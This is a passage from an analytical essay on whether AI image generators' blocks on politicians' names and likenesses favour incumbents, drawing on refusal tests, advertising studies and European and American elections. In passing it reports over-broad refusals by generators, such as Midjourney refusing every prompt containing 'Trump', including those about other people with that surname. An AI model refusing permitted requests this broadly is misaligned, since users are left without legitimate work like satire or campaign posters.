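Repeating the Princeton test with cartoons could fill some of this gap with little extra work. Greene and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to begin every prompt with "A photograph". If someone reran the same headlines with prompts that began with "A cartoon", hardly any of the resulting images could pass as evidence of a real event. A filter aimed at deception should then block far fewer prompts, while a filter aimed at politicians' names would block about as many as before. The researchers also call for more work on which actions and kinds of figures lead to a refusal.

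The tests show what a motivated person can get from a product. Different research is needed to measure how many such people there are, how many voters believe them, and how much harm the pictures do. NewsGuard counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms across 12 online platforms by October 26, 2026, but EconoTimes points out that the tracker does not establish how many involved AI. CJR concedes that deepfakes did not play a large part in the 2024 election, which CCDH had been worried about.

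Jacob Shapiro, one of the Princeton researchers (no relation to the governor in the prompts), wants ongoing public-interest audits of every system with a large user base. He told Princeton SPIA that the companies have "huge power over what you can or cannot do with their tools" and no obligation to disclose their policies. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing could hinder such audits.

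## Whether restrictions protect politicians already in office

Outside tests record which pictures a generator refuses to make, but they don't measure which candidates the refusals hurt. A company that blocks every politician's name can fairly claim to treat them all alike. The rule might still help politicians already in office, because their challengers have fewer other ways to get noticed.

### How an equal ban could favour incumbents

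Voters usually know an incumbent's name already, journalists routinely report what a mayor or senator does, and paid staff write the press releases. A challenger has to make or buy most of that attention. A generator that produces a decent poster for almost nothing is therefore worth more to a challenger than to an incumbent who already employs a designer. If the developer blocks both from using it for political imagery, the challenger loses more, much as the pensioners' party did under the Norwegian advertising ban in *TV Vest*.

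Satire adds to the imbalance because cartoonists mostly draw people in power, since a joke about an unknown council candidate needs explaining. A ban on politicians' likenesses therefore spares incumbents more ridicule than it spares challengers. An opt-out list has the same effect if incumbents are more likely to have someone to fill in the form.

The argument that restrictions protect incumbents rests on a weak assumption, that challengers depend more on the banned tool. Without the tool, the incumbent in a hypothetical race reaches 90,000 voters and the challenger reaches 20,000.

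| Voters reached, in thousands (invented) | Incumbent | Challenger | Challenger's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool adds 10 for each | 100 | 30 | 23% |
| Tool adds 60 for the incumbent, 10 for the challenger | 150 | 30 | 17% |
| Developer bans the tool for both | 90 | 20 | 18% |

The ban hurts the challenger compared with the first row but helps slightly compared with the second. If a candidate reaches *f* voters by other means and *t* through the tool, a ban lowers the challenger's share of total reach only when *t* / (*f* + *t*) is larger for the challenger than for the incumbent. An incumbent who relies heavily on the tool can therefore lose more than the challenger from a ban that applies to both, even with far greater reach by other means.

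### Why challengers might need the protection

Deepfakes may do more damage to people voters barely know. A voter who has watched a president for years can judge a fake picture of the president taking a bribe against what they already know, and reporters will check it within hours. The same voter may never have seen a real photograph of a council candidate, and there may be no local reporter to check a fake one. On this view, blocking deceptive likenesses protects challengers most.

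A fake picture can probably change voters' opinion of a candidate they know almost nothing about, but forgers have less reason to target obscure candidates, and a generator often can't draw them. A truthful poster can also change voters' opinion of such a candidate as easily as a forgery can.

Another reply is that restrictions on the big commercial generators hardly matter, because a well-funded campaign can hire designers or run an open-weight model. This could hurt challengers, since the restrictions would then limit only campaigns without money. But open-weight models are free to download, so a poor campaign with one technically minded volunteer could use them too. The net effect on challengers depends on how many of them have such a volunteer, and nobody seems to have counted.

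### Who advertised on Facebook

The closest case researchers have measured is online political advertising, which is also cheap and which companies have also restricted for everyone at once. *Political Advertising Online and Offline* (Fowler, Franz and colleagues, 2020) compared the television and Facebook adverts of candidates for federal, statewide and state legislative office in the 2018 American elections. Of the 7,298 candidates in the data, 6,024 advertised only on Facebook, 1,032 used both, and 242 used only television.

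The difference was greatest in small races. Fewer than 10% of state legislative candidates advertised on television, but nearly 40% did so on Facebook. For most offices, challengers came closer to matching incumbents' advertising on Facebook than on television, and in the races furthest down the ballot they were more likely than incumbents to advertise on Facebook. Travis Ridout, one of the researchers, said in Washington State University's *Facebook political ads more partisan, less negative than TV* that social media can help candidates with few resources, including challengers and people who are not already well known.

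Candidates also attacked their opponents less on Facebook than on television and used more of their Facebook adverts to promote themselves. So a ban on cheap advertising would, at least in races like these, remove many adverts that introduce candidates to voters as well as those that attack opponents.

These findings support the first half of the incumbency argument, that challengers depend on cheap tools, but they are weaker evidence of how much challengers depend on them. Candidates as a group spent about ten times as much on television as on Facebook, and Fowler and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between incumbents and challengers in that gap. Their data also show who advertised but don't measure whether the ads won votes.

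### Six weeks without political adverts

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) tested the second half in an experiment on 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users during the 2020 presidential election, reported in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. For the last six weeks of the campaign, Meta, which owns both networks, replaced all political adverts in the feeds of some randomly chosen users with other adverts. For another group of Facebook users, it removed only the adverts that campaigns had targeted using their own lists of people. Meta collaborated on the project but could not block publication.

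The average Facebook user in the comparison group saw 23 political adverts a week. Removing political adverts had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout, donations or opinions of Donald Trump, then the incumbent. The result held for Democrats and Republicans separately.

The experiment is a poor guide to the candidates who matter most for the incumbency argument, so its finding that adverts do little doesn't rule out that removing them protects incumbents. By the autumn of 2020 nearly every American had an opinion of both Trump and Joe Biden. Campaigns showed most of their adverts to their own supporters, and 46% of the presidential adverts asked for money, while 26% tried to persuade. Allcott and colleagues warn that adverts may have larger effects earlier in a campaign and where opinions of the candidates are less settled. Opinions are less settled about first-time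 candidates for state legislatures and most challengers in small races.

On the broader of their two definitions of a presidential advert, the best estimate for 2020 was 0.35 net votes for every 1,000 times an advert appeared, with a plausible range from about zero to 0.75. They compare this with a study of Facebook adverts about incumbents' performance in Mexico's 2018 municipal elections, which produced an estimate of 23 votes, about 66 times as many, though the true effect could be anything from slightly negative to about 50. Adverts about a mayor's record may matter much more than adverts about a president, or the Mexican estimate may be mostly noise.

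Even the 2020 result doesn't rule out effects large enough to matter in a local race. The study could exclude only effects above 30 net votes per $1,000 of advertising, while an earlier study of television estimated about six. Thirty votes would hardly matter in a presidential election, but candidates have won council seats by fewer.

### Google and Meta leave the European market

In October 2025, Google and Meta went much further than the experiment and stopped selling political adverts throughout the European Union. They were responding to the regulation on the Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising, which restricts such adverts without banning them. According to Brussels Signal (2025), it requires a label on each political advert and disclosure of who paid, how much, and for which election or policy debate. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) adds that advertisers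 may not profile people by their political opinions and need people's explicit consent to use their data for political targeting.

Google and Meta gave somewhat different reasons. Kroeber-Riel (2024), writing for Google in *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, argued that the definition of political advertising could cover so many issues that the company could not reliably identify the adverts at scale. Euronews notes that the definition covers adverts meant to influence legislation as well as election campaigns. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta blamed "unworkable requirements", mainly the limits on targeting and the legal uncertainty.

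The companies responded to a broad legal category by refusing all adverts that came near it, as a cautious developer of generative models might refuse prompts. Meta's own category included "social issues", and CJR's *Meta’s Ban on Political Ads in Europe Unsettles Newsrooms* (2025) reports that it caught adverts by news organisations as well as parties. Politicians could still post for free, but they could no longer pay Meta to show the posts to more people.

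Kroeber-Riel said that cheap online adverts are particularly valuable to smaller campaigns. Google has a commercial interest in making this claim because it makes its money from advertising, but the American data also support it.

### What happened to small parties

The Dutch voted on October 29, about three weeks after the adverts stopped. Denk, a small party that mostly represents minority communities, had used Facebook to reach people interested in Arabic pop music, Turkish television dramas and couscous. Its head of communications, Bilal Gacha, complained in Bloomberg's *Dutch Far Right Gets Unexpected Boost From AI, Political Ad Ban* (2025) that the "online level playing field" Meta had created was gone.

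ODIHR's *The Netherlands, Early Parliamentary Elections, 29 October 2025* (2026), an election observation report from the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, records that some parties lost a cost-efficient way to reach a wider audience and that parties had to rely more on traditional media, where access tended to favour the larger ones. This is close to what we would expect if restrictions protect incumbents. But the observers did not estimate how many votes any party lost, and large parties are not always in government.

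In eight of the ten EU countries covered by AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025), centre-left and centre-right parties together had accounted for at least half of political spending on Meta's platforms, so big, rich parties lost the most advertising. The researcher behind the figures still thinks the withdrawal was a disaster, partly because pensioners' parties, animal rights parties and regional movements had used targeting to find their few voters. Mayoral candidates had also relied on it to reach only their own city.

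Germany's far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75% of political advertising spending on the major platforms in the three months before the 2025 federal election, while the Greens spent about ten times as much. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* argues that the withdrawal of political adverts therefore probably helped the party in the 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt, because its rivals lost a tool and it kept its large unpaid following. If so, a ban that applied equally to all parties helped a challenger. The group, which tracks political adverts, inferred this from spending and did not measure any effect on votes. But Belga's *Vlaams Belang criticises EU and Meta over political advertising restrictions* reports that the Belgian far-right party complains that opposition parties are losing vital access to the public.

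### Orbán's lost adverts

In April 2026 Hungary's ruling party, Fidesz, lost so badly that Péter Magyar's opposition party, Tisza, won a constitutional majority (Teczár, 2026, *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective*). Hungary had looked like the place where a ban would most help an incumbent, because Viktor Orbán's Fidesz had governed for 16 years and dominated the media. Kész (2025), a former Hungarian MP, made the usual incumbency argument in *The democracy paradox* a month before the withdrawal, warning that the withdrawal could help regimes like Orbán's drown out opposition voices.

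The forecast did not account for who had been buying the adverts. Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026) puts spending by Fidesz and its allies, including government agencies, at €9.2 million in the first nine months of 2025. That was 87% of all political advertising on Google and Meta in Hungary; everyone else spent about €1.4 million. Tisza's candidates had fewer followers than their Fidesz rivals, but their unpaid posts got twice as many reactions. Hungary therefore resembles the second row of the invented example, where the incumbent depends more on the tool.

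Journalists at Lakmusz, a Hungarian fact-checking outlet, think the withdrawal did more good than harm because it disrupted propaganda by the governing party, Fidesz, according to UTS. They may well be right about the propaganda. The claim that the withdrawal made Fidesz lose the election is harder to support, since a party that loses by that much after 16 years in power has usually upset voters in other ways.

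Fidesz also kept advertising. SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* reports that 14 of its candidates placed 181 adverts on Facebook in January 2026, and that Meta removed 19 of them as political. The rest promoted surveys, local events and the candidates themselves, without party branding. Allied groups relaunched adverts as soon as Meta took them down, opened new pages, and disguised a warning about property tax as a cartoon of a fox talking to other animals.

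Evasion on this scale takes money and staff, so a badly enforced ban can favour the government even when its wording is neutral. Enforcement was also weak outside Hungary. *Meta's own ban on political advertising "is not working"* (Dutch News) reports that University of Amsterdam researchers found more than 500 adverts by parties and local candidates among about 7,000 Dutch adverts. *EU political ad rules leave elections open to foreign manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) describes Meta and TikTok selling adverts to candidates in Cyprus despite the platforms' own bans.

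Political Capital found that pro-government campaigners in Hungary used AI pictures and videos most intensively, and that such material seemed to get past the platforms' filters more easily. One group allied with the government ran 15 versions of an AI-made video of an invented phone call between Magyar and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The video reached hundreds of thousands of people although Meta removed it. An effective restriction on generators would therefore probably have hampered the incumbent more than the challenger.

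### Blocked names and unfamiliar faces

An image generator may fail to show a politician because a filter blocks the name, or because the model was trained on too few photographs of the politician's face to reproduce it. This complication doesn't arise with advertising.

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems, tested Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 3 before the 2024 European elections. Its journalists wrote four harmless prompts, such as one for a candidate giving a speech to a crowd, and tried them in English and German with the names of the main democratic parties' candidates in Germany. They collected 8,700 pictures. Kayser-Bril reports in *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* that convincing likenesses were rare, although the tools refused to make only 40 pictures, almost all of them for German prompts.

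The generators usually drew someone other than the politician named in the prompt. Prompts about Alexandra Geese, a Green candidate, sometimes produced pictures of geese. DALL·E also replaced names with descriptions, such as "a blonde female politician" for Hannah Neumann, so its results reflect both OpenAI's safeguards and the model's inability to depict some politicians. Midjourney refused any prompt containing "Trump", including prompts about other people with that surname.

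The candidates who saw the pictures were relieved. Geese thought the failures made disinformation harder, and Sergey Lagodinsky, another Green, was glad that the big generators did not make deepfakes too easy during a campaign. Carola Rackete, the Left party's leading candidate, did not want anyone pictured without consent. Their reaction supports the view that lesser-known politicians value protection from fakes. But the journalists asked the people in the pictures, not cartoonists or campaign volunteers.

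Svenja Hahn, a liberal candidate, was already a member of the European Parliament and joked about how many Svenja Hahns there were. Holding office evidently does not always make a politician famous, and image generators render famous faces more accurately. For these generators, the incumbency argument therefore applies fairly well to presidents and senators, but much less well to the average member of a parliament.

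The table sets out what a user would typically get.

| Person requested | No block on names | Block on politicians' names |
|---|---|---|
| Famous incumbent | A recognisable likeness | A refusal or an unnamed politician |
| Little-known challenger | A stranger | A stranger, or a refusal if the filter knows the name |

When a generator doesn't block images of politicians, supporters can make flattering pictures of a famous incumbent and opponents can make insulting ones, while a lesser-known challenger gets neither. A block removes both kinds of picture and changes little for the challenger. Whether this protects incumbents depends on whether people mostly use generators to praise them or to mock them, which tests so far have not shown.

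Models can also produce poor likenesses of well-known challengers if they were trained before those people became famous, because they had few photographs to learn from. This may explain the poor likenesses of Zohran Mamdani in the October 2025 tests that CJR reported, even if neither Grok's developer nor Meta disfavoured him. The disadvantage did not stop Mamdani from winning the election for mayor of New York the following month.

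A developer can quickly lift a block on a politician's name, but if the model hasn't learned the politician's face, the developer has to retrain it or let users supply photographs. Allowing photographs helps a challenger who wants a poster more than it helps a satirist who wants to mock that challenger, because OpenAI requires consent for uploaded pictures, which candidates can easily give but satirists will seldom get from their targets.

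Grok would appear perfectly even-handed in a test that counts only refusals, because it accepted every name, even though users could get a good likeness of some candidates and not of others. The Princeton comparison of blocking rates for eight politicians has the same limitation, because all eight were prominent enough to be on a national ticket or in the running for one.

### Spending on AI adverts in the 2026 midterms

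Published bans on campaign images did little to restrain well-funded campaigns in the American midterms. By mid-October, campaigns and their allies had spent $137 million on AI-made adverts, according to Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. Republican campaigns and allied committees made more than 80% of the adverts, often using AI to place opponents beside divisive figures such as Hillary Clinton.

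The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had a lower count. Dale Leal (2026) reports in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the group found 164 AI-made adverts and $80 million of spending by early September, and more than 200 adverts and $100 million a month later. Total spending on campaign advertising had passed $10 billion by then, so AI-made adverts accounted for a little over 1% even on the higher figure.

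The September figures average nearly $490,000 per advert. Hardly any of that can have gone on generating the pictures, since most of the expense is in getting people to see them. A free generator closes only part of the gap between rich and poor campaigns, and it most helps candidates who can spread a picture without paying, as Tisza's candidates did in Hungary.

The Republican share is not evidence about incumbents, because neither count separates them from challengers. Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, but many of their candidates were challengers in their own races. In Texas, where neither candidate held the Senate seat, Ken Paxton's campaign ran an advert that showed the Democrat James Talarico rewriting the Book of Genesis, using remarks Talarico had made. A notice that AI had generated some of the video appeared after 20 seconds. Brumfiel (2026), in *As campaign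 season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, reported that it was still unclear in September whether such adverts bring out voters.

No published study appears to have measured the effect of image restrictions on election results. Measuring it would be difficult because developers usually change a rule for all their users at once, which leaves no comparison group, and anyone whose prompt is refused can try another product. Developers could at least show whom their rules affect by publishing separate refusal counts for prompts about officeholders and prompts about their challengers. OpenAI's total of 250,000 rejected requests in 2024 did not separate the two.
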